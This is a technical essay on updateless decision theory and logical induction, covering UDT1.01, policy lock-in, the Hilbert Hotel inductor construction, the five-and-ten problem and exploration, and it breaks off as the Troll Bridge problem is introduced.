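More experience won't change the agent's policy, because the agent correctly predicts that it will play 0 in each situation and that changing either action alone would make things worse. Its early expectation about its own behaviour was self-fulfilling. This form of lock-in doesn't require a false belief about the past, and the bound on total influence doesn't prevent it.

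A logical inductor might not even take the agent to a local optimum here. Three pairs of probabilities are consistent with the agent's rule: 0 in both situations, 1 in both, and 1/3 in both. With 1/3 in both, the agent is indifferent in each situation, so its actions could look random with the right frequencies. If they were also independent of each other, its average payoff would be 1/3, less than it gets by always playing 0. The theorem doesn't exclude this pair, because it is about sentences that refer to their own prices, and here each action depends on the price of the other.

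### Why UDT1.1 searches whole policies

UDT1.1 avoids the problem by comparing the four deterministic policies directly. Playing 0 in both situations has utility 0.5, playing 1 in both has utility 1, and the two policies that play different actions in the two situations have utility 0, so UDT1.1 chooses to play 1 in both.

Dai had originally expected UDT1.0 to find the best policy without such a search, because it accounts for logical correlations between different instances of the agent. It would find the best policy in the matching game if the agent believed that, if it chose 1 in one situation, it would certainly choose 1 in the other. But the two situations give the agent different inputs, and a program can return 1 on one input and 0 on another. UDT1.0 therefore succeeds only if its prior happens to contain the right correlation.

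A gradient step can do worse than UDT1.0. Demski's *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019) at first equated UDT1.0 with the combination of CDT and SIA in Taylor's condition, and described UDT1.1 as UDT1.0 with coordination added. Demski withdrew the claim that UDT1.0 and the combination are equivalent after Dai objected in a comment that UDT1.0 coordinates better.

Dai's example is a version of the absent-minded driver. A driver passes two junctions that look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving the road at the first junction is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving on at both is worth 2. If he drives on with probability q each time, his expected utility is

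(1 − q) × 1 + q(1 − q) × 0 + q² × 2 = 1 − q + 2q².

UDT1.0 treats the two junctions as a single input, so it evaluates "drive on" as applying at both, which is worth 2. A driver who uses CDT with SIA and expects always to leave concludes that he must be at the first junction. If he drove on, he would leave at the second and get 0, so he leaves now and gets 1. The slope of his expected utility at q = 0 is −1, so gradient ascent also keeps q at 0.

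### Whether a larger policy space helps

Diffractor acknowledges that gradient ascent can miss the best policy, but expects it to work well in practice because the space of policies has so many dimensions. Intuitively, an agent is stuck only if every small change makes things worse. If each of ten changes were equally likely to help or hurt, independently of the others, all ten would hurt in only 1 case in 1,024. With a million histories, some change would almost certainly help.

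This intuition is right in the interior of the matching game's policy space. Both slopes are zero there only at x = y = 1/3. Near that point, expected utility is 1/3 + 1.5ab, where a and b are the changes in x and y, so raising both probabilities or lowering both increases it. But the policy that traps the agent is at a corner, where both probabilities are already 0 and can only increase. An agent that always plays the recommended action with probability 1 usually moves toward a corner.

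Adding situations doesn't necessarily help an agent escape a worse policy. Suppose an agent faces ten situations and gets a utility of 1 if it plays 1 in all of them, 0.5 if it plays 0 in all of them, and 0 otherwise. If it starts by playing 0 everywhere, changing between one and nine of its decisions lowers its utility to 0. Now suppose it starts by playing 1 with the same probability in every situation. With two situations, gradient ascent leads to the better outcome if that probability is above 1/3. With ten, the probability has to be above about 0.48.

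The expectation is more accurate if the decisions form many small groups. For example, an agent might play fifty separate copies of the two-situation game, with utility equal to their average and all hundred starting probabilities chosen at random. In each copy, gradient ascent leads to the worse outcome if x + y starts below 2/3, which happens with probability 2/9. The agent reaches the better outcome in all fifty copies only about 3 times in a million, but its average utility is 8/9, or about 0.89. If it instead starts by playing 0 everywhere, its utility stays at 0.5 in every copy.

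A large policy space can make gradient ascent good enough, as Diffractor hopes, when the starting point is varied and mistakes in one group of decisions don't ruin the others. A large space doesn't help much when many decisions have to change together, and Diffractor gives no proof that such cases are rare.

Random changes can get the agent out of the matching trap if it can practise. In each practice round, the agent picks one of the two situations at random. With probability e^(−αU), where U is the utility of the previous round and α is a positive number, it resets its action there by tossing a coin. Otherwise it changes nothing. In the long run, it spends time at each pair of actions in proportion to e^(αU), so with a large α it almost always plays the best pair. With α = 10, it plays the best pair in more than 99 percent of rounds, but an agent that starts by playing 0 in both situations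 takes about 600 rounds on average to reach it. With α = 20, the share rises to 99.99 percent and the average wait to about 88,000 rounds. An agent that meets each history at most once would have to simulate these rounds, using its own estimates of what the predictor would do.

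## Which earlier beliefs to consult when influence must be learned

An agent that simulates a predictor, or works out which action is worth playing more often, needs to know its own influence. In a locally affine environment, each influence m_b(h) is a fact on which all the agent's earlier and later selves agree. A real agent would have to estimate these influences, and its estimates would change as it thought more. A traveller in the desert may believe that being willing to pay raises the driver's chance of stopping by 90 percentage points. In town, after thinking about how drivers judge people, she may lower that estimate to 0.1 percentage points. Paying is better under the old estimate, but keeping the money is better under the new one. Selves that disagree like this can act against each other, so the agent needs a rule about whose estimates to use.

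### Plannable and unplanned observations

A *plannable observation* is one that the agent can decide in advance how to react to. Histories are plannable, because a policy lists what to do at each of them. An *unplanned observation* is any other information that affects what the agent does. Diffractor uses both terms in *UDT1.01*, and counts the agent's estimates of expected utility, its influence and its own habits as unplanned. If one of these estimates had been different, the agent would have acted differently, so it reacts to the estimate just as it reacts to what it sees. But no policy on the tree of histories lists that reaction.

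Even if the plan also specifies how to respond to these estimates of influence, choosing it well requires observations that it leaves out, however large it becomes. Suppose that an agent on the two-observation tree estimates its influence before each decision and rounds the result to one of 100 values. It can then be in 100 different situations at the empty history and in 100 × 2 × 100 = 20,000 after the first observation, so the number of policies that never randomise rises from 8 to a number with 6,051 digits. To choose among them, the agent would have to know, for example, how its action in the case where it estimates an influence of 0.03 affects expected utility in the case where it estimates −0.02. It could only find this out by thinking further, and the enlarged plan doesn't say how to react to the results of that thinking.

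Putting everything into the prior doesn't help either. Working out the implications of a prior rich enough to describe predictors and the agent's own behaviour takes a lot of computation, and the agent observes the results of that computation too.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes a compromise in which a logical inductor runs for a limited time and then chooses the policy for everything that follows. The post calls this "just a dirty trick", because it works only if the inductor stops after its beliefs have become sensible but before it has learned the facts that the agent would do better to ignore. The right stopping time differs from one fact to another, so a single stopping time won't suit an agent with many decisions to make.

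We therefore need to consider rules that can react to observations the agent hasn't planned for. Diffractor calls such a rule a broad policy. It is an algorithm that takes the agent's current beliefs and returns an action. An earlier self can't foresee those beliefs, so the agent's later behaviour looks random to the earlier self. If 30 of 100 equally likely estimates would lead to action 1 at history h, the earlier self can treat this as π(h) = 0.3.

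### When it pays to wait

The argument for letting a later self decide rests on a simple inequality. Let x be what the agent will learn, y its action and f(x, y) the resulting utility. Then

max_y E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max_y f(x, y)].

On the left, the agent chooses one action before it learns x, and on the right it learns x first. For every x, the best action given x is at least as good as any fixed action, so choosing after learning x is also at least as good on average. Suppose exactly one of two bridges is safe, and the agent assigns probability 0.6 to the left one. It crosses safely with probability 0.6 if it chooses now, and with probability 1 if it first checks which bridge is safe.

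For plannable observations, a plan can do just as well as waiting. If g is a rule that lists an action for each x, then

E[max_y f(x, y)] = max_g E[f(x, g(x))],

as long as the probabilities of x don't depend on g. In Parfit's Hitchhiker they do, so the rule "pay in town" beats waiting to decide there. But to find this rule, the traveller has to know that the driver responds to it, and an agent may need experience or a long calculation to learn such things.

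Now suppose an agent is considering whether to commit itself to an action or leave the choice to a later self. Let V(A) be the value, by its present beliefs, of committing to action A now. Let Q(A) be the value that the later self will assign to A, which the agent doesn't know yet. If the later self's estimates are right on average, waiting is worth E[max_A Q(A)], and

E[max_A Q(A)] ≥ max_A E[Q(A)] ≥ max_A V(A).

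The step from left to middle is the inequality above. The step from middle to right assumes that E[Q(A)] is at least V(A) for every action, meaning that the agent doesn't expect its later self to value an action less than a commitment to that action is worth now. Diffractor argues that, under this assumption, logical inductors come to favour thinking for longer before they decide. In the limit, an inductor's present estimate of a quantity agrees with its expected later estimate, so more thinking can only improve the choice.

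The assumption fails when the commitment itself changes what others do. Suppose that in the game of Chicken described earlier, Alice's opponent is too simple to predict her but can see her commit, for example by throwing her steering wheel out of the window. If she commits to daring, the opponent swerves and she gets 0. If she waits, the opponent dares. Her later self then correctly values daring at −10, because they would crash, and swerves for −1. Committing is therefore worth one unit more than waiting, even though her later self makes no mistake.

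It also fails when the agent can foresee that its later self will misjudge an action. Suppose A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.5, but the later self will value A at only 0.3. The later self will then choose B, so the agent gains 0.1 by committing to A now. Overrating B causes the same loss. If the later self values B at 0.8, it will choose B, and E[max_A Q(A)] will put the value of waiting at 0.8 when it is only 0.5.

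Waiting can be valuable even in problems that reward updatelessness. Imagine a mugging based on two random bits. The first is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second matches it 75 percent of the time. If the second bit is 1, Omega pays 2 dollars to an agent that would have paid 1 dollar had it been 0. An agent that always agrees to pay gains 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 dollars on average. If it can look at the first bit and agrees only when that bit is 1, it gains

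0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = 0.625 dollars.

This works only if Omega leaves the first bit unchanged when it considers what the agent would have done. If Omega imagines both bits as 0, an agent that looks first never receives a reward but still pays when the bits are 1 and 0, so it loses 12.5 cents on average. Whether the agent should use what it has learned depends on what Omega holds fixed, which is a question about influence.

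### The four terms of UDT1.01

The decision procedure that gives *UDT1.01* its name weighs four kinds of consideration. Three correspond to the kinds of influence defined earlier, and the fourth covers cases where waiting is predictably a mistake.

| What the term counts | Whose beliefs it uses |
|---|---|
| Causal effects on what happens next | The agent's present beliefs |
| Retroactive effects on an earlier event | Those of the earlier self whose situation the decision affects |
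| Cross-branch effects on histories that didn't happen | Those of the last self that didn't yet know which branch would happen |
| A correction for predictable later mistakes | Those of the earlier self that expected the mistakes |

For retroactive and cross-branch effects, the agent uses the beliefs of its latest self that could still commit and had not seen the outcome. Suppose Omega will toss the coin for a counterfactual mugging at noon on Wednesday, with the earlier stakes of 100 and 10,000 dollars. On Monday the agent knows almost nothing about Omega and estimates its influence on the reward at 0.005. On that estimate, being willing to pay has an expected gain of 25 dollars and an expected cost of 50. By Wednesday morning the agent has studied Omega's record and estimates its influence at 0.8, so the expected gain is 4,000 dollars. On Wednesday afternoon it knows the coin landed tails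 and sees no gain from paying. UDT1.01 uses the Wednesday morning beliefs, so the agent pays.

Diffractor rejects each alternative. On Wednesday afternoon the agent would treat the result as settled, which is the reasoning its earlier selves would have wanted to prevent. On Monday it would have preferred to postpone the commitment until it knew more. Its future beliefs aren't available yet. It also can't rely on the beliefs it would have had if the coin had landed heads, because it might be unable to work them out, especially if the "coin" is a mathematical fact, and because a self on another branch can't bind it.

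The correction appeared in the derivation but was not in Diffractor's original version of the procedure. An early commitment can have a power that a later self fails to take into account, as when Alice throws away her steering wheel. The correction gives weight to the earlier self's expectation of that failure, so it roughly corresponds to the amount by which V(A) exceeds E[Q(A)].

All the terms except the causal one depend on influence measures. If the agent believes that its decisions rarely affect earlier events or other branches, those terms are usually small, and its present beliefs about ordinary consequences determine what it does. A bound on influence protects later judgement in this way. But the bound of 1 followed from the requirement that a real environment's outputs be probabilities. In UDT1.01, different selves estimate the influences, and nothing so far prevents those estimates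 from adding up to more than 1. The protection therefore depends on how the selves estimate influence.

Earlier beliefs enter the decision as weights, so later findings can outweigh them. Suppose a past self thought that keeping a promise was worth 0.1 through its effect on someone's trust, and that breaking it would never gain more than 0.05. If the agent now finds that breaking it would gain 0.5 on the same scale, it breaks the promise. In Diffractor's example, a promise meant to hold when one life is at stake need not hold when the whole world is at stake. If the agent can find a plan that also keeps the promise without giving up too much value, it follows that plan. A partner who predicts the agent well will foresee these exceptions, so the agent can't expect the trust that an unconditional promise would bring.

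### A claim of local optimality

Diffractor claims that UDT1.01 is the best algorithm to use a little more often. If an agent at some history h runs an algorithm A with a small probability ε, and otherwise behaves as before, its expected utility changes by about ε times some slope. The claim is that no algorithm has a higher slope than UDT1.01, whatever the history and the agent's current behavior. An agent that keeps improving its choice of algorithm in small steps would therefore end up running UDT1.01 at every history.

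"Always play action 1" is also an algorithm, even though it ignores the agent's beliefs, so the claim implies that, at least for small changes, thinking never does worse than a simple commitment made in advance. Diffractor asks at least this much of any updateless procedure, since an agent shouldn't have reason to regret being able to think.

Like the gradient steps in the previous section, the result is about small changes. So in the game where two decisions have to match, a UDT1.01 agent that expects to play 0 in both situations would stay at the worse of the two matching outcomes.

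Diffractor calls the assumptions behind the claim concerningly strong. The published posts don't state them in full or prove the result, so readers can't check how much the claim covers. Diffractor also found that one can't simply use a logical inductor to supply the beliefs UDT1.01 needs. The procedure describes how to combine estimates from different selves, but the agent still lacks a suitable way to make those estimates.

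### The update that keeps track of other branches

The way UDT1.01 divides up effects becomes clearer in a simpler theory that also makes early and late selves agree. In infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy, an agent considers a set Ψ of possible environments and judges each policy by its worst result:

min over e in Ψ of E_{π,e}[U],

where E_{π,e}[U] is the expected utility of policy π in environment e. Each environment reacts only to what the agent actually does. But which environment is worst can depend on the whole policy, so the set as a whole can behave as if something had predicted the agent. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the theory "basically solves" counterfactual mugging and similar problems, for which people had invented updateless decision theory without ever fully formalising it.

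When the agent observes a history h, it replaces each environment by three things: the probability λ of reaching h, the environment as it continues from h, and a number b. This number is the probability of not reaching h, multiplied by the expected utility in that case. The agent then judges its options by

λ × (expected utility after h) + b.

In the following example, there are two possible environments, and the agent reaches h with probability 0.5 in both. At h, it must choose between a safe option and a bet. If it doesn't reach h, its utility is 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second.

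| | λ | b | Safe option after h | Bet after h | λ × safe + b | λ × bet + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Second environment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Worst case | | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Beforehand, the agent plans to take the bet because its worst case is 0.45, not 0.20. If the agent reached h and looked only at what could happen from there, it would compare 0.2 with 0.4 and change its mind. With λ and b, it makes the same comparison as before and sticks to its plan.

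In UDT1.01, causal effects correspond to the environment after h, retroactive effects to λ, and cross-branch effects to b. To calculate λ and b, the agent has to know how it would behave if h didn't happen, but not how it will behave after h.

Diffractor infers from this that an agent may not need a complete account of how each decision affects each event. An earlier self could instead keep one estimate per action at each future history, of how that action would change expected utility from its current level. For two actions, two observations and ten steps, this reduces the roughly 4.2 million numbers estimated earlier to about 2,000, apart from a constant factor. But fifty steps would still take about 2 × 10¹⁵ numbers, too many for an early self to write down, so it would have to work out the ones that a later self asks for.

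### How long an early self may think

A belief of this kind is an algorithm that answers questions such as "what does playing 1 at history h do to expected utility now?" Longer questions take longer to read, so the algorithm must be allowed some extra time for them. If it gets too much, however, the answer no longer reflects what the early self believed, because the later self has in effect done new thinking.

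A mugging based on a mathematical fact shows why this matters. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin in Nesov's problem with the parity of a distant digit of π. With Diffractor's stakes, Omega asks for 10 dollars if the trillionth digit is even. If it is odd, Omega pays 100 dollars to an agent that would have paid had it been even. For an agent that can't compute the digit, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 dollars, as with a coin. This is called a *counterlogical mugging* because, if the digit is even, the world in which the agent receives the reward is logically impossible, rather than just one that didn't happen.

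*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* concludes from this, uncomfortably, that if an agent can't compute the digit but has to write a program to face Omega, it will want the program to pay. This holds even if the program has far more computing power and finds the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* adds that the same program should compute the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet. No reward then depends on what the program would have done if the digit were different, so it gains by learning as much as it can before betting.

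But few people would pay if Omega used the third digit of π, which is 4. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* asked what would happen if Omega replaced the digit with 0, and how anyone could work out what an agent would do if 0 were odd. Whether the agent should pay has to depend on what its earlier self could have worked out. If it depended on what the agent knows now, the agent would lose money by becoming smarter. An agent that already knew the answer when it could first commit had no reason to accept the bargain.

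Diffractor proposes giving the early self thinking time in proportion to the length of the question. The number one trillion has 13 digits and one quadrillion has 16, so a question about the quadrillionth digit gets only slightly more time than one about the trillionth. Neither amount is nearly enough to compute the answer, so the early belief stays near 50 percent and the agent pays.

The same rule also determines when the agent should refuse to pay. If Omega uses a sequence with a 0 at every even position and a 1 at every odd one, and asks about position 206,892,346, the agent needs only the last digit of the position to know the answer. If Omega instead specified the billionth digit of π by saying "one plus one plus one" until it reached a billion, the agent would have months to compute the digit and could keep its money.

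A limit on thinking time can also help with cooperation. A small agent may be willing to cooperate with a much larger one only if it can follow the larger agent's reasoning. If the larger agent uses its full power to predict the small one's move, both may end up defecting. The larger agent can make its decision easy to predict by relying on its early, simpler beliefs.

This doesn't settle what Omega should compute. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Omega finds the part of the agent's program that calculates the digit and replaces its output with the opposite answer. An agent may calculate the digit in many ways, some of which Omega won't recognise, so the result can depend on how the agent's program is written. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* reports a related difficulty. Its proposed agent was uncertain about which mathematical theory it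 was in, but the digits of π follow such a simple computational pattern that a powerful inductor would predict them anyway. Being unsure which axioms hold is different from being unsure what a computation will output. A commenter on the earlier post notes that the problem is well defined if Omega asks only what the agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even, because Omega can then run the agent on that message.

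The early self must also consider how Omega chose the digit. Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* point out that it could have picked a question whose answer it already knew. If Omega always picks an even digit with probability q and chooses fairly otherwise, a policy of paying is worth

45 × (1 − q) − 10 × q

dollars, which is positive as long as q is below about 82 percent.

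### Why an ordinary inductor can't answer later questions

In the original construction by Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader's order for one sentence can depend on the price of any other. Finding prices at which all orders balance is a *fixed-point problem*, because the orders depend on the prices they help to set. A single price can't be computed alone, since it depends on all the others. The number of sentences the market considers on day n also grows only as a power of n. If it considered n² sentences, it would cover 2,500 on day 50, but there are about 10¹⁵ possible histories of fifty observations.

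We cannot let a trader wait for a question, then calculate its order for that day and sentence alone. A later self could ask about any of infinitely many sentences, and the price of each could depend on all the rest, so no algorithm can find the prices in general. We also could not check whether the trader had enough money, because this would require adding up what it would spend on every sentence. The budget is essential, since a logical inductor works by making traders who bet badly run out of money.

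### The Hilbert Hotel

Diffractor solves both problems by restricting which prices a trader can see. We can picture the sentences as rooms in a Hilbert Hotel, which has infinitely many floors. A sentence's floor number is its length in symbols. Each floor has finitely many rooms because only finitely many sentences have a given length.

Traders start each day on the ground floor and carry their money upwards, betting as they go. Longer sentences are on higher floors. On floor n and day m, a trader may use only prices from day m or earlier, and only for sentences on floor n or below.

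To find a price on floor 3 on day 2, we then need only the prices on floors 1 to 3 on days 1 and 2. This gives six fixed-point problems, which we can solve one after another, each with a finite number of sentences. For floor 200 on day 10, there would be 2,000 problems. The number is always finite, but the computation may still be enormous because a high floor can contain a huge number of sentences.

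The budget is also local, so checking whether a trader can afford a bet doesn't require computing what the trader would do on higher floors. Suppose a trader brings 8 dollars to floor 1, spends 3, leaves 1 there for the next day and carries 4 up to floor 2. On floor 2 it can spend those 4 dollars plus whatever it left there the day before. When a sentence turns out to be true, the trader collects its winnings on the ground floor the next day. It can also bring unspent money back down by buying shares in a long sentence that is obviously true and waiting for the proof.

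An agent on day 1,000 can now work out what it would have believed on day 10 about a sentence it had never considered. It runs the day-10 market up to the relevant floor, without using any proof that arrived later. Each trader may run for extra time in proportion to the length of the sentence, as in the rule for counterlogical muggings.

Diffractor's general version, which allows groupings other than by length, puts sentences into finite batches and specifies which batches can depend on the prices of which others. Each batch may depend on only finitely many others, and never on a later day's prices. There must always be a higher batch to which traders can move their money, and each day must have a lowest batch where they can collect their winnings. Smaller batches would leave fewer prices to balance at once.

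### What the hotel's rules prevent

If current prices in an ordinary inductor predict that the market's estimate of some quantity will rise, a trader can profit by buying shares in the quantity now and selling them later at the predicted higher price. In the hotel, the sentence about the later estimate may be longer, which would put it on a higher floor, and a trader on the lower floor has no access to its price. Merging the lowest floors would let short sentences depend on one another, but only up to some fixed length. Diffractor had used this kind of profit argument to show that an agent would want to adopt UDT1.01, but hasn't found a way to make it work under the hotel's rules. This is one reason the inductor and the decision procedure still don't fit together.

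Prices on very high floors are also unreliable. A trader that carries all its money upwards for ever without spending any loses it, because the money never returns to the market. To be safe, the trader has to leave almost everything on the way up. If it leaves half on every floor, less than a millionth remains after 20 floors. A more patient trader that has saved even a ten-thousandth of the first trader's starting money for the higher floors can then outbid it there and set absurd prices.

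Traders who go very high also have to wait a long time for the proofs that return their money. Suppose a trader goes up to floor 2ᵐ on day m and gets its money back on day 2ᵐ. If it starts on day 2, it can trade again on days 4, 16 and 65,536, and then not until a day whose number has 19,729 digits. It could correct the prices of very long sentences, but on most days it has no money to trade with.

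Diffractor is fairly sure that, for any constant c, sentences of length up to c × n are well priced on day n once n is large enough, and thinks any fixed power of n could replace c × n. Beyond that, the longer the sentences, the fewer the days on which they are well priced. A question about a history has to spell that history out, so questions about very remote histories are long, and early beliefs about them will be worthless. These beliefs do little harm if the early self also assigns those histories almost no influence on its own situation, because the agent will then ignore the beliefs and consult a later self.

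## How a logical inductor can misjudge its influence and lose little money

An early self that can answer later questions may still answer them wrongly. UDT1.01's protection against lock-in depends on early selves assigning little influence to most later decisions, and Diffractor warns that a logical inductor may not do this. Traders can drive a price to an extreme with very little money, so the market's prices can imply that the agent's action in each of a great many situations would noticeably change expected utility. Such beliefs tend to lock in terrible decisions permanently, but the traders behind them staked so little that they lose almost nothing if they are wrong. Diffractor gives no calculation, but one follows from how traders bet on conditional claims.

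### Betting on what an action would do

The market has no share in "o would happen if the agent did A". It has shares in "A" and in "A and o", and their prices give the probability of o given A:

q = (price of "A and o") / (price of "A").

If "A" costs 20 cents and "A and o" costs 6 cents, q is 0.3. A trader who thinks this is too low can buy one share of "A and o" for 6 cents and sell 0.3 shares of "A", also for 6 cents. The trader pays nothing overall, and the result depends on what the agent does:

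| What happens | Income from "A and o" | Owed on 0.3 shares of "A" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't take A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent takes A and o happens | $1.00 | $0.30 | +$0.70 |
| The agent takes A and o doesn't happen | 0 | $0.30 | −$0.30 |

This is a *called-off bet*, meaning that the trader bets on an outcome given an action and loses nothing if the agent doesn't take the action. If o really follows A half the time, the trader gains an average of 20 cents each time the agent takes A, which is the market's error. In general, if q is too low by δ and the agent takes A in round t with probability ε_t, the trader's expected gain in that round is δ · ε_t. If q is too high, the trader makes the opposite bet.

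When A is unlikely, a large error about what A would do barely changes share prices. Suppose a share of "A" costs a tenth of a cent and o follows A 10 percent of the time, but the market puts that chance at 90 percent. A share of "A and o" then costs 0.09 cents when it should cost 0.01 cents. The market is wrong by 80 percentage points about what A would do, but anyone who wanted to keep it wrong would overpay by only 80 cents per thousand shares.

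An agent that estimates its influence from these prices compares the probability of o given A with the probability of o given its other action. If it almost always takes the other action, the probability of o given A comes from bets that almost never go ahead.

### When the total loss stays finite

A logical inductor rules out only unlimited gains at limited risk, so whether an error can last depends on the sum of δ · ε_t over all rounds. If ε_t is 2⁻ᵗ, the chances add up to 1, and a trader who bets one share a round can expect to gain at most δ in total. Even an error of 0.9 can last forever, because it costs the market only 90 cents. If ε_t is 1/t, the chances add up to about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds and 14.4 after a million, and they keep growing without limit. A trader who sizes its bets sensibly could then exploit the error, so the market must eventually correct it.

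Larger bets don't help the trader in the first case. It could keep its expected gain at δ by betting 2ᵗ shares in round t, but it could then lose 2ᵗ · q dollars in a single round, and a trader whose possible losses are unlimited doesn't exploit the market. A trader with a limited budget gains only when the agent takes A, and the agent, which takes A with probability 2⁻ᵗ in round t, will almost certainly do so only finitely many times.

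Chances of 1/t are enough only if the results arrive promptly. The post *a difficulty with density zero exploration* describes the problem for a trader that sells shares in the claim that the agent will try an unusual action. If the agent never does, the trader keeps the money from every sale. But until the result is known, each share could cost it a dollar. With long delays, these possible losses can grow without limit, and a trader that limits them may trade too little to earn an unlimited amount.

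For example, suppose the share costs 1/t dollars on day t, the result arrives on day 2t, and the trader can have only one unsettled share at a time. The trader sells on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so it earns at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 dollars. If results arrived the next day, it could sell every day and earn 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … dollars, which grows without bound. Called-off bets can be delayed in the same way, so an error about A could persist even if the agent takes A infinitely often.

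The theorems on unbiased prices by Garrabrant and colleagues contain a matching condition. They give each day i a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and consider the average

Σ w_i · (price of the ith sentence − its truth value) / Σ w_i,

where the truth value is 1 or 0. If the weights add up to infinity and an efficient calculation can produce them from the market prices, this average keeps returning to zero, and if it converges, it converges to zero. The weights can single out certain days, such as those on which a price is above 50 cents. But if the agent takes A only finitely many times, the days on which it does so have a finite total weight, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

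Averaging over all days instead can hide the error. With δ = 0.5 and ε_t = 1/t, the trader has gained about 7.20 dollars after a million days, an average of seven millionths of a dollar per day. The average goes to zero even though the total grows without bound. So the ban on exploitation forces the correction here, not the fact that average errors vanish.

### The five-and-ten problem

Scott Garrabrant, who led the work on logical induction, has described two obstacles to basing decisions on an inductor. The first is that an agent can't observe the results of actions it doesn't take. In his example, the agent chooses between 5 and 10 dollars in every round, and its utility is the amount divided by 10. It uses the market to estimate its utility given each action, then takes 5 dollars if the estimate for 5 is higher and 10 dollars otherwise.

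Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor with which the agent ends up always taking 5, although we would expect it to learn to take 10. One trader starts with most of the money and uses called-off bets to hold the estimate for 5 at about 0.5 and the estimate for 10 at about 0, so the agent takes 5. The trader's bets about 5 are accurate and its bets about 10 are called off, so it loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The other traders don't have enough money to change the estimates much. If the results of a round arrive too late for the next one, the trader can do the same on rounds that are further apart.

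The agent loses half a unit of utility in every round while the market loses nothing. The table shows the losses from the same error over a million rounds if the agent sometimes took 10 for some other reason. In the table, the market loses money to a trader who bets one share per round against the estimate for 10.

| Chance of taking 10 in round t | Market's expected loss | Utility the agent loses |
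|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 500,000 |
| 2⁻ᵗ | $1 | about 500,000 |
| 1/t | $14 | about 499,993 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | 495,000 |

In the first two rows, the error can last forever. In the third, the market must eventually correct it if results arrive promptly, but that may take more than a million rounds.

A commenter asked whether a single rich trader represents the real difficulty. The reply was that nobody can analyse these markets very precisely, so researchers look at the worst case, and that such cases probably correspond to real problems in very capable agents. The commenter also proposed adding traders with enough money to keep the market's probability of each action above some minimum. This doesn't work, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes 10, whatever probability the market gives that action.

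Another commenter pointed out that the example has a solution if the inductor respects ordinary logic and gives probability 1 to everything already proven. The agent can prove that taking 10 yields a utility of 1, so the estimated utility of taking 10 must also be 1. But an agent needs an inductor mainly for decisions whose consequences it can't prove.

The agent can also be interpreted as preferring 5, although it was supposed to maximise a given utility function and by that function it loses half of what it could have had. This interpretation treats the order of traders as part of the agent's character. The standard algorithm adds traders in some order, early ones have the most influence, and a different order would produce an agent that takes 10.

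### Paying for evidence with exploration

The usual remedy is forced exploration, which makes the agent take every action now and then. In Garrabrant's version, if the market's probability that the agent will take 5 is below ε, the agent takes 5, and likewise for 10. Otherwise it compares the two estimates as before. The market can't predict when exploration will happen, so exploration is effectively random relative to the market.

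With ε = 0.01, the rich trader loses about one dollar per share every 100 rounds by holding the estimate for 10 at zero, so it eventually runs out of money. Garrabrant concludes that the agent then takes 10 almost all the time, in the sense that the fraction of rounds in which it takes 5 keeps returning to ε or less.

Here, exploring by taking 5 in 1 percent of rounds loses an average of only 0.005 per round. But exploration is dangerous when an action can do lasting harm. An agent that explores a fatal option with 1 percent probability in each of 1,000 decisions has about 1 chance in 23,000 of surviving. If the agent reduces exploration quickly enough to make it safe, it may explore too rarely to correct the market.

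*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) makes testing more systematic. Its agents face decisions repeatedly and don't know all the logical consequences of what they know. Roughly, a rational agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose predictions of high rewards prove correct. In the five-and-ten problem, the hypothesis "take 10 and receive a utility of 1" proves correct whenever the agent tests it, so the agent can't settle on 5. But some hypotheses will predict high rewards for fatal actions, and testing one of those would kill the agent.

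### Exploration and predictors

Garrabrant has a further objection to exploration. Taking an action because it looks best and taking it because an exploration rule demands it can have different effects, especially on anyone trying to predict the agent. He changes the five-and-ten problem so that utility is

(amount taken + 100 × P(5)) / 1,000,

where P(5) is the market's probability that the agent will take 5. The agent gets a small benefit from taking 10 and a much larger one from being predicted to take 5. This is essentially Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people it expects to turn down a small sure gain, except that here the predictor has exactly the same beliefs as the agent.

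If the agent explores in 1 percent of rounds, its utility is as follows:

| | Utility if it takes 5 | Utility if it takes 10 |
|---|---|---|
| It usually takes 5, so P(5) = 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| It usually takes 10, so P(5) = 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

In both rows, taking 10 is better by 0.005, so the agent learns to take 10. It receives 0.011, although a habit of taking 5 would have given it 0.104.

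Every number in the table is correct, so no trader can profit by correcting it. The agent's mistake is to treat these differences as its influence. If P(5) matches the frequency p with which the agent takes 5, average utility is

(10 − 5p + 100p) / 1,000 = 0.01 + 0.095p.

Taking 5 more often therefore raises utility at a rate of 0.095, although exploration suggests that it lowers utility by 0.005. The market's P(5) doesn't depend on whether the agent is about to explore, so exploring never changes that round's prediction. More exploration of this kind would make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

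The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Garrabrant considers an agent that plays against an equally powerful opponent who tries to imitate it. The agent starts by cooperating. The opponent can't foresee its random defections, so the agent gains from them and learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and increasingly defects too, but the agent doesn't connect that with its own choices.

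### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results due to Sam Eisenstat, is a harder test of exploration. An agent gets a utility of 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying off it. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10 instead.

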